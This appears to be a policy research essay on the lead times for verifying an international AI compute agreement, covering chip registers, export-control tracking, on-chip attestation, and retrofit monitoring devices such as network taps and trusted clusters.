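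Real shipments have been growing at close to the rate in the example. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman. American companies were also selling to China. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that, according to congressional records, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there. So even for legal sales, outsiders have a better idea of the maximum than of how many chips arrived.

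The uncertainty is much greater for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they don't show how they reached the estimate. Even the bottom of that range is far more chips than a violation would take. A verifier who had to subtract such an uncertain number from China's declared stock would learn very little from the result.

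Court cases give firmer figures, though only for single schemes. US prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say the scheme diverted some $510 million of equipment to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025 (Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises the charges). At the 2025 price, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer after paying for the rest of the server. Under the first table's assumptions, that many chips could pass 10^26 operations in under three months. The prosecutors also say that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. No court has ruled on the charges, but they suggest that inspectors should run the machines as well as count them.

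The nonprofit C4ADS identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025, and linked $4.6 billion of purchases to a single Singapore company, Megaspeed International, which American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted all its chips there. With a shared register, investigators could check that claim against serial numbers.

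Besides smuggling, IFP lists three ways China obtains computing power: licensed sales, chips that foundries such as TSMC make for companies in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers, and cloud services. Chips obtained through foundries could be in use without ever appearing in Nvidia's sales records, which is a reason to start the count at the factory. With cloud rental, the chip is in its registered location, but the user is in another country. The White House says the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, was trained this way on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

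### What export control already pays for

The US government wants to know where American chips go even if there is never a treaty, and by late 2026 that interest had advanced chip tracking more than any interest in an AI agreement had. The main measure is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

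Accounts differ on what the Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports the House committee on China as saying that it would make the Commerce Department implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a lighter law that does not force companies to build in location tracking, accepts some of their existing security practices and allows waivers. The text that passed in committee supports the lighter reading. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Commerce would choose among these. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections on a predictable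 schedule give the owner time to move things, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice.

Two other features of that text matter more for a treaty. First, Commerce would have one year to impose the requirement, but only with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This would bring existing tools into use but give nobody a reason to invent better ones. Second, the requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On a plain reading, a chip already in a foreign data centre that never changes hands would not be covered, so the Act would slow the growth of the backlog without clearing it. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little in the final negotiations.

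A separate bill could help with the chips that have already gone missing, because informants can report chips that will never respond to a location request. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their reports (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Its sponsor's office cites at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

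Nvidia has built its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators install on their servers. It sends data from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the underlying technology can estimate a chip's country from the delay in its communications. When the software first appeared, in December 2025, Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 and by early November was requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use it. On 30 November, just before Congress questioned Huang about smuggling, the company extended the requirement to all foreign "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

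The step from a voluntary product to a requirement took about a year. Eight months before the November announcement, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could of course do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A company that would have to pay for a tool may say it is years away partly as a bargaining position.

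The software still covers only part of the stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that more than 100,000 chips are on the system, about a ninth of the number that Washington approved for export to China in six months. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has announced no deadline for customers to comply and no penalties for those who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that cryptographic proof of a chip's identity is available only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software can also report on the H100 and H200, which belong to the generation before Blackwell, but a verifier who distrusts the owner has much less reason to believe those reports.

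### From one government's rules to a mutual agreement

Under export rules, the main question is whether a chip has gone to China. Under a mutual agreement, China could keep its chips, and the verifier would want to know whether they are in the declared building. Locating a chip to within 1,000 km can answer the first question but not the second. A server next to the data centre could locate it more precisely, since a signal round trip of 0.1 milliseconds puts the chip within 10 km. But at that range, small delays inside the chip affect the timing as much as the distance does, and the host country would have to accept another state's server on its territory.

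The American rules also leave out chips inside the United States, which Beijing would want counted, and Huawei's chips. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau use chipmakers' customer records to maintain a registry of AI chips. It assumes that tighter controls on manufacturing equipment will leave virtually all production to American companies. Huawei still ships too many chips for that to be true today, and a treaty register would need production records from Chinese factories on the same terms as everyone else's.

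Tracking might push buyers towards chips that nobody outside China can count. The Townhall column compares the Chip Security Act with a 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers began to market satellites without American parts. The comparison offers some support, but Huawei's sales nearly doubled before any tracking requirement took effect, so that growth had another main cause, probably the limits on American sales themselves. China is also unlikely to accept Nvidia's software as a neutral source of evidence.

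The work that would carry over is mostly administrative: serial numbers, sales records, a legal duty to report transfers, and inspectors with some practice. Export control already pays for much of this for American chips abroad, so a funder interested in treaties can probably add little there. Each country's register of its own chips at home is neglected. Washington and Beijing could each start one without the other's consent, and it would be useful under almost any limit on training. Neither would trust the other's register, but inspectors could test it by sampling years later if someone had recorded the serial numbers at the time.

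## Attestation built into chips: design cycles and replacement of the stock

A register can show which building a chip is in, but not what the chip is calculating. Attestation could provide that information, because the chip itself would sign evidence of its activity. Many AI chips on sale already do a simple version of this, but a version that a rival government could rely on would need stronger hardware, which reaches data centres only as their owners buy new chips.

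### From a secret key to a signed report

In outline, attestation works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret key in the chip, where the owner cannot read or change it, and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small program stored permanently inside it checks that the next piece of software carries an approved signature, and will not run it otherwise. That software checks the piece after it, and so on. Engineers call this secure boot.
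3. As each piece loads, the chip computes its hash, a short number that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone had changed a single character.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, uses the random number to confirm that the report is new, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

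In commercial products, the chip's maker usually decides which software to approve. Baker and colleagues suggest that the maker's approval keys could be revoked and the authority passed to a verifier.

After these steps the verifier knows which software started, but not how large a training run was. For the verifier to learn the size, the approved software has to keep records as it runs. Baker and colleagues outline "workload certificates", in which the chip signs a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, the software could count the operations on each chip, and the verifier could add up the signed totals.

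The approved software also has to stay in control after the chip has started. A counter inside the chip could count the clock cycles in which the chip runs anything else, or verifiers could demand a new report at random times. Even then, an owner might disguise a model or its data so that the software records them as something harmless. Baker and colleagues treat this as an open research problem that more secure hardware alone would not solve.

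### What chip makers already sell

Nvidia sells attestation as part of a feature called Confidential Computing. A program runs in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to see into, and a signed report lets a customer confirm this before sending data. Most customers use it to hide their data from the cloud company whose chips they rent.

A second use would interest inspectors more. Two parties can each encrypt their information and release it only to one program, on one set of chips, after both have read the program's code. A verifier could supply secret test questions and a developer its model. The program would run the test and report a pass or fail without showing the developer the questions or giving the verifier a copy of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that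 develops privacy tools.

In late 2024 Nvidia's H100 supported Confidential Computing on single chips, and Scher and Thiergart thought that extending it to groups of chips, as frontier training would require, might not be too difficult. Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have also built or announced versions, so both sides of a Chinese-American agreement would have existing work to build on. Developers have released a limited form of workload certificate as open-source software. The basic mechanism therefore needs little invention, and the long lead time comes from making it secure against a government.

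### When the owner and the maker work together

Commercial security usually assumes that at least one party is honest. A bank that rents chips may distrust hackers, other customers and even the cloud company, but it trusts Nvidia. Under a treaty, an American AI company, Nvidia and the US government might all cooperate to mislead a Chinese verifier. The Chinese government could likewise ask Huawei to help mislead an American one. Several security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said such scenarios differ from the ones they normally work on.

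A valid signature is poor evidence to someone who distrusts the company that made the keys and approved the software. The owner also keeps the chip on its own premises and can tamper with it undisturbed. Secure boot must therefore at least be tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves traces, and inspectors would have to check a random sample of chips for them.

The commercial record gives little reason to think that present chips would survive this kind of attack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel reports that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Confidential Computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. Chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no bug bounty programme when Baker and colleagues wrote. Many of the experts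 recommended giving chips a region devoted only to security, because a simpler component is easier to secure, but leading AI chips lack one.

The iPhone's history gives some hope that devices can be secured against their owners. In the early and mid-2010s, owners often bypassed the phone's secure boot, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. However, this took Apple years even though it wanted to keep owners out, and under a treaty the chipmaker might be helping the owner.

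The protection a verifier needs depends on which country is checking the other. If the United States checked Nvidia chips in China, it would have to suspect only their owner, because the maker would be on its side. If China checked Nvidia chips in the United States, it would have to suspect both the owner and the maker. Today's attestation is much closer to being useful in the first case, but a mutual agreement needs checks in both directions, so it has to wait until attestation also works in the second.

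### Open designs and sacrificed chips

Baker and colleagues list three remaining hardware tasks. Engineers have to produce open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper protection. Someone has to develop a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Then the leading manufacturers have to adopt the designs.

An open design would let both governments' experts look for weaknesses in the same plans. Open-source security components already exist. Open processors are far slower than AI chips, but the security part of a chip doesn't need to be fast. The verifier would still have to confirm that the open component actually controls the rest of the chip.

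Checking a finished chip against its design takes two comparisons. Technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope to see whether the physical layout matches the declared layout. They then check that the declared layout matches the circuit the designer says it built. Companies already use these techniques to investigate faulty chips and settle patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. Inspectors could reduce the work by examining only the security component, or save time by dividing the layers among many copies of the chip and scanning the copies simultaneously.

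The process destroys the chip, so inspectors would test a random sample. The sample of 300 from the earlier register example would work here. At $30,000 a chip it would cost $9 million, a small sum beside the price of a large data centre. The comparison shows only that the chip follows its design, so experts still have to check the design for deliberate weaknesses.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilot projects, then having the best available teams try to break the result, and only then manufacturing the chips. These steps have to happen one after another. Engineers can often correct software after a chip is sold, but if an attacker finds a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, the chip has to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and by one estimate Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips of all kinds in 2023 alone.

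The early steps need no treaty. University laboratories could publish open security designs and practise comparing chips with them while the United States and China still refuse to discuss limits. Yet as of early 2025 most of these problems were receiving little or no work. Early adoption is harder, because Nvidia and Huawei would have to disclose parts of their designs and perhaps accept a slower chip or a later release. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is difficult to persuade companies to give up performance for security. Customers who want to protect valuable models would put some pressure on chipmakers, but governments might have to add to it.

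### Chips that can only run models

A different approach is to make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but can't practically train one. If an agreement restricted training but allowed companies to serve customers, a data centre full of these chips would need much less monitoring.

Today's specialised chips do not meet this standard. Companies such as Amazon have designed chips for efficient inference but had no reason to make them bad at training, and engineers have already adapted Amazon's Inferentia to train models. Other designs perform operations in a fixed order that suits inference and lacks the steps needed for training. Scher and Thiergart expect such chips to be useful for domestic regulation, where developers are less capable and more law-abiding, but think a determined state could probably get round the restriction. They say a chip robust enough for a treaty may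 be effectively impossible.

They estimate that developing and testing one would take two years or more, with mass production to follow. Their summary table gives one to four years. For a related idea, chips with fast connections only to a fixed group of perhaps 128 others, the estimate is three to five years.

The distinction between training and inference may also blur during that time. Scher and Thiergart point out that future developers might spend most of a training budget on running existing models to produce training material, and only a small part on adjusting the new model. Inference-only chips could then perform most of the computation for training. Introducing them would also leave in place the general-purpose chips already in use, which could still be used for training. It seems unwise to delay an agreement until this technology is ready.

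### What fits into two to five years

Scher and Thiergart estimate that new general-purpose chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's stock. They give one to four years for a protected execution feature like Nvidia's and one to five for tamper-proof chips. They call the assumptions behind all these figures "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the numbers.

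Nvidia's product releases suggest that a new generation of AI chips takes over roughly every two years, or a little faster. The then new H100 led a surge in computing capacity in 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that during 2025 the next generation, Blackwell, largely displaced the H100 and its successor, the H200, in sales. Nvidia began shipping the following generation, Rubin, in 2026, though it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Designing a generation can take longer than the gap between releases, because a company can work on several at once, and a security feature that misses one generation has to wait for the next.

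Features also spread more slowly than chips. Epoch AI found that in past cycles, new number formats, which speed up calculation by storing each number less precisely, took three to four years to reach widespread use. Buyers wanted those formats because they got more work out of each chip. Fewer buyers would be eager for a security feature that mainly reassures a foreign government, although a government order could speed up its adoption.

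Given these precedents, two years looks too short unless existing security features turn out to be nearly good enough. Five years is more plausible but leaves little time to replace a failed design. In the earlier model, if the lead time is two to five years and the tolerable delay is one year, the required head start is one to four years.

A treaty need not wait that long, because governments could begin with other forms of monitoring. Baker and colleagues expect attestation to become practical later, after states have started with methods that are closer to ready. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that relies on separate verification hardware, so it could begin without new AI chips. Attestation is more precise than measurements taken from outside a chip, and their errors matter more each year as developers learn to do more with less compute. The main reason to start attestation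 research early is therefore to help an agreement work well in its later years.

### How quickly new chips take over

Once secure chips go on sale, the time they need to fill the stock depends mostly on growth. Suppose that the world's total compute is 1 on the day sales begin, that it grows by a factor g each year, and that owners retire nothing. After t years the total is g^t. The old chips still amount to 1, so their share is 1/g^t and

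share of compute in new chips = 1 − 1/g^t

The best recent figure for g is about 2.6, the one-year growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026. Other estimates are close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the stock roughly tripled in 2025 and projected that it would grow two to three times in 2026. The amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

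| Growth after secure chips go on sale | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles each year | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Compute grows 2.6 times each year | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| Compute triples each year | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 44% | 65% | 76% |

At the current rate, new chips would make up 85 per cent of compute after two years. A lead time of five years would leave three for design, attempts to break the design and first production, while two years would leave no time for this work unless negotiators accepted a lower share of new chips.

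The last row shows how much longer replacement would take if spending stopped growing. It starts from growth of 2.6 times a year, then assumes that annual spending stays flat while each dollar buys about 30 per cent more compute every year, the historical rate that Epoch AI gives. New chips would take between five and six years to reach 90 per cent of the stock, compared with about two and a half years at the current rate. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, but it may not keep growing. An agreement to slow AI could itself reduce demand for chips, and governments would then wait longer for the chips meant to verify its limits.

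The formula also assumes that every chip sold after the starting date has the feature. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for just over 60 per cent of total compute. If Nvidia alone adopted the design and kept a 60 per cent share of sales, secure chips would make up about 57 per cent of compute after three years and could never exceed 60 per cent. An agreement would also need to include Google, Amazon and, above all, Huawei.

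New chips often wait weeks or months before data centres switch them on, which slightly slows the replacement of older stock. Retiring old chips speeds it up, but perhaps not by much over three years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI rents most of its chips on long contracts that keep them in use for several years. Companies may also sell old chips to other buyers instead of destroying them.

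The percentages in the table measure computing power. The number of chips changes more slowly because new chips are faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips by its supplier Broadcom grew by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in computing power. Inspectors who had to visit or count the old chips would therefore find more of them than one would expect from the percentages.

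### The large remainder

As with unregistered chips, fast growth shrinks the old chips' share of the total without removing any of them. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If that total kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would reach about 135 million by the end of 2027 and 350 million by the end of 2028. If a secure chip went on sale in January 2029, chips equivalent to 350 million H100s would already have been sold without its protection. After three more years, the older chips would make up only 6 per cent of the world's compute, but one ten-thousandth of them, equivalent to 35,000 H100s, could perform more than 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

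Whether the remaining old chips are dangerous depends on the provision. If the agreement aims to stop any state from getting far ahead of the best permitted models, old chips matter less each year, since the side with most of the compute can usually build the stronger model. If it aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, old chips may matter more each year as training methods improve. An agreement with a fixed limit therefore needs a way to deal with old chips, even if they are a small share of the stock.

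If the secure chip went on sale in January 2028, the unprotected stock would be equivalent to 135 million H100s, over 200 million fewer than if it went on sale a year later. In practice, a security feature has to be introduced with a new generation of chips, and missing a generation that lasts two years would multiply the unprotected stock by nearly seven. That is a reason for makers to include security hardware before anyone has signed an agreement, even if it stays unused. But if they adopt a design before enough people have tried to break it, millions of chips could ship with a flaw that nobody can repair. Funding serious attacks on prototypes now would reduce both this risk and the risk of missing a generation.

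Governments could also require owners to switch off the old chips. That would be extremely expensive at first, but after three years of growth at the current rate the old chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the world's compute. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown fairly easily at declared sites, because an AI chip needs power, cooling and network connections, and a chip stacked on a table has none of them. Chips in undeclared buildings would remain a problem for the register. A government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to monitor the old chips by attaching equipment to servers already in use.

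## Devices added to existing data centres: the shorter route

A retrofit device is monitoring equipment that technicians add to chips or servers already in use, which avoids the wait for a new generation of chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimated that wait at 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time to redesign the chips and replace old ones in frontier development. Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor and a sealed enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. Equipment that stays outside the servers might be ready sooner, though it gives the verifier less information.

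### What each device records

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. The simplest tap for optical fibre is two glass strands fused together, so that some of the light crosses into the second. A small processor computes a hash of each piece of copied data and sends the verifier only the hashes. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a hash, but if the data centre's operator later produces the data, the verifier can check that it matches. Similar equipment already copies and timestamps the trading traffic of the Frankfurt stock exchange.

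The cheapest place for a tap is the edge of the building, where a few fibres carry all the questions, answers and commands that pass between the chips and the outside world. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by Cankaya, estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Taps on the optical links between servers would record parts of the calculation itself, but they would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the price of the data centre and would probably have to sample the traffic. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, which technicians cannot split like fibre. Taps for those links would need help from component makers and at least a year of work before manufacture could begin. Baker and colleagues also expect that the connections of individual chips would be very difficult to tap.

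A bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave a group of chips. Serving customers needs little bandwidth because most questions and answers are text. For a busy site, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 256 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, with each token sent in a message of about 200 bytes. Together the chips would send about 0.8 gigabits a second.

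Training needs far more bandwidth than serving customers, because the groups have to keep exchanging corrections to the whole model. For a model of a trillion two-byte numbers, one round of corrections is 2 terabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit link. A run with 100,000 rounds would take about 50 years. A group under a one-gigabit limit could therefore serve customers but could hardly join a large training run. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train with fewer exchanges, and it would not suit a site where the agreement permits large runs.

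Power sensors measure how much electricity the chips use. During large training runs, power use often follows a regular rhythm because thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step. When the chips serve customers, power use varies with demand. Petrie and Aarne point out that power readings are hard for an owner to falsify without altering the hardware. If the declared work accounts for only 70 per cent of the electricity, the verifier can ask what used the rest. But power readings alone would not show which model was running.

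Other sensors would detect radio signals or sounds that a server could use to send data without going through the cables. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, proposes that these sensors send the verifier only an alarm, so that they could not be used for spying.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, requires the most access to the machine. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-resistant enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a simpler, secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can encrypt or block it. For example, the secure processor could count the operations in a training run and stop the run at 10^26. Changing its rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties. If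 somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

An agreement that only needs verification could use a simpler enclosure that shows signs of tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this enclosure would probably be faster to build, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Technicians could retrofit the secure processor by plugging it into a spare server slot or by replacing the server's network card with it. The owner might be able to disconnect it more easily than a processor built into the chip, so the enclosure would have to prevent or reveal disconnection.

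### From declaration to verdict

About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits met in Berkeley for two days, probably in early 2026, to plan verification tools for a future AI agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, initiated the workshop. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the participants mostly agreed on a first version to build. The inspected party would declare its work, and the verifier would check the declarations using a trusted cluster (a small computing facility that both sides have vetted) and devices outside the chips.

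Technical papers soon followed. The current version of the research note on taps appeared in April, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative released the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues on 28 April. Cankaya later combined the parts in the working draft for MIRI that also describes the sensors.

Suppose that a company declares that a certain group of chips only runs an approved chatbot for customers, and that a customer asks the chatbot a question. In Cankaya's draft, the verifier could check the answer as follows:

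1. The question enters through a tapped fibre and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with all the other traffic.
2. The tap computes hashes and sends them to the verifier. A splitter on that link gives the company a copy, so it can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The company keeps the original data, the settings it used and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
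4. Perhaps weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one for this answer. The company must put the matching data into the trusted cluster. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the company has failed the check.
5. The trusted cluster runs the declared model on the same question with the same settings. A different answer would lead to an investigation, since the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty.
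6. If the answers match, the trusted cluster checks the work against the rules, for instance whether the model is on the approved list.
7. The trusted cluster releases a verdict, which need only identify the hashes it checked and whether they passed.

The trusted cluster would be inside the company's facility, so the confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. As with the chip register, the verifier would check only a random sample. With 3,200 checks, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, however much traffic the site handled.

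But sampling works only if the forbidden activity leaves records. A company could secretly train a model inside the building and send nothing out until it had finished, though it would then have to get the model past the gateway. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a fully used site with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second in small variations in its AI's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The trusted cluster would expose those variations if it could reproduce every answer exactly. They estimate that another route would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so smuggling out the same model that way would take over 20 million years.

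The verifier could also look for hidden work directly, for example by filling the memory of a group of servers with random data and then asking for random pieces of it back. If the correct pieces come back fast enough, the memory had no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the servers' working memory would take tens of minutes and filling their drives hours. The servers could do no useful work during the test, so the test is better suited to occasional checks.

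The scheme assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables, which guards, inspections and sensors would have to ensure. It also depends on chip tracking to find the building. Cankaya agreed with this point when a reader raised it in a comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the draft's online version.

The design is easiest to use where chips only serve customers. A few hundred chips there can form a closed group that exchanges modest traffic with the outside. A training run joins many such groups, so the verifier has to enclose the entire run or tap the much faster links between the groups. Cankaya suggests starting with the chips that serve customers, and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a verifier could use this early version at sites that claim not to train anything, and send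 most of its human inspectors to the few sites that do train models.

### Where one to three years would go

The following table shows how the work on a retrofit device could take one or three years. The division into stages is illustrative.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Serial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 months | 6 months | Partly: teams can design the processor, enclosure and software at the same time |
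| Prototype | 2 months | 6 months | Yes: needs a design, and often parts that take weeks to arrive |
| Adversarial testing and repairs | 3 months | 12 months | Yes: needs a prototype, and each repair needs another test |
| Manufacture | 2 months | 6 months | Must follow testing, but several factories can work at once |
| Installation | 2 months | 6 months | Must follow the first deliveries, but many teams can work at once |
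| Total | 12 months | 36 months | |

The two cases differ most in adversarial testing. If each cycle of repair and retesting takes four months, two serious flaws add eight months. Hiring twice as many testers may only reveal the flaws sooner.

Installation is easier to speed up. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If a team needs two hours to fit and seal a device on each server, 100 teams working 40-hour weeks would finish in a little over six weeks. A gateway at the edge of the building would be even faster to install, since it needs equipment only on the outgoing fibres.

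Researchers can do the first three stages without a treaty. If they finish them before governments decide they want an agreement, the remaining lead time falls to between 4 and 12 months, which fits within the one-year delay assumed earlier. This is a strong argument for an early start, because most of the expensive work, making and installing the devices, can wait for the decision.

However, the head start may be worth less than this because governments might not trust other people's tests. Beijing would probably want its own experts to attack an American design, and Washington would want the same for a Chinese one. If these extra tests took six months, the remaining lead time would be 10 to 18 months. Publishing designs and inviting researchers in both countries to attack them could save some of that time, but intelligence agencies are unlikely to reveal all their methods before a treaty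 exists.

Cankaya set a requirement that governments be able to install the proposed system in weeks or months, but nobody has yet shown that a working system can meet it. To save time, the draft uses parts that suppliers already sell and keeps the taps too simple to run changeable software, which gives attackers less to exploit. The trusted cluster needs far more complicated equipment than the taps do.

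### Why the trusted cluster may take longest

A tap only has to compute hashes, while the trusted cluster has to handle models, customers' data and the verifier's tests. The inspected party has to trust that the cluster will not leak secrets, and the verifier has to trust its results. Scher and Thiergart worried that the two sides might need years to satisfy themselves about all the cluster's suppliers.

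Experience with nuclear arms control suggests that even this could be optimistic. Cankaya notes that researchers in that field have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. The change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope, so comparing the chip with its published design could miss it. A reader of the draft replied that statistical tests of the chip's output would catch that attack. That may be right, but inspectors would still have to anticipate other attacks.

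Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely give up on building complex chips that both sides trust. Each government would instead bring its own computers to the trusted cluster. Both sets would process the same data in isolation, and a verdict would be released only if their results matched. The two sides would need to jointly inspect only the simple components that control where data can go, such as fibre splitters and one-way links, which contain no computing logic that could hide a malicious program.

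The computers that each side trusts would have to be simple and therefore slow, while running a large AI model takes fast, complicated chips. Cankaya would divide the work between the two kinds of hardware. Ordinary AI chips would rerun the model, and a simple trusted processor would compare their results with the answer the inspected party had reported. The AI chips would not have access to that answer, so a compromised chip could not fake a match.

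If this arrangement works, the two sides can avoid years of jointly checking suppliers. Cankaya's draft presents it as a design for experts to criticise before anyone attacks a version in the laboratory. The design has to meet a stricter standard than the gateway, because even a few leaked bits could matter when the verifier's computers are handling the other side's secrets. The trusted cluster might fit into three server racks, which guards could watch much more closely than a whole data centre.

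Some of the components are already available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could use proven technology to build data centres that protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. The recommended features include one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system. But a trusted cluster has to admit equipment from its owner's enemies, which the owner of a data centre like those RAND describes can keep out. The findings therefore give more support to the feasibility of the components than to the feasibility of a cluster that both sides could trust.

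The need to reproduce a model's answers exactly could also cause delay. One reader of the draft objected that every program would have to behave identically each time, and that a single update could break this. Cankaya replied that models usually give identical results under fixed conditions, and had tested this by repeating runs, including on different hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also released code designed to give exactly repeatable results. The reader agreed about answering questions but maintained that repeating part of a training run would be harder.

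False alarms could take longer to deal with than any of the hardware. If AI inspectors inside the trusted cluster have to judge whether customers used a model for something forbidden, they will sometimes accuse an honest company. After enough false alarms, a dishonest company could dismiss a real detection as another mistake. The parties would have to measure the error rate in trials and agree how to investigate each alarm. A rule that permits only listed models avoids most of this problem, because it only requires checking whether a model is on the list. Negotiators who wanted an early agreement could begin with such rules.

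### What became of the 2024 forecast

In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* forecast that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate and document "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, about 16 months later. The component technologies ranged from level 2 (roughly an idea on paper) to level 6 on the memo's scale of technical readiness. The aim was to bring all of them to at least level 7, which usually means a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

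Petrie and colleagues wrote in a report from the same month that the research and development would probably take several years. The two statements are compatible, since a prototype can exist long before a device is ready for mass production, but someone quoting a lead time could easily confuse the two milestones.

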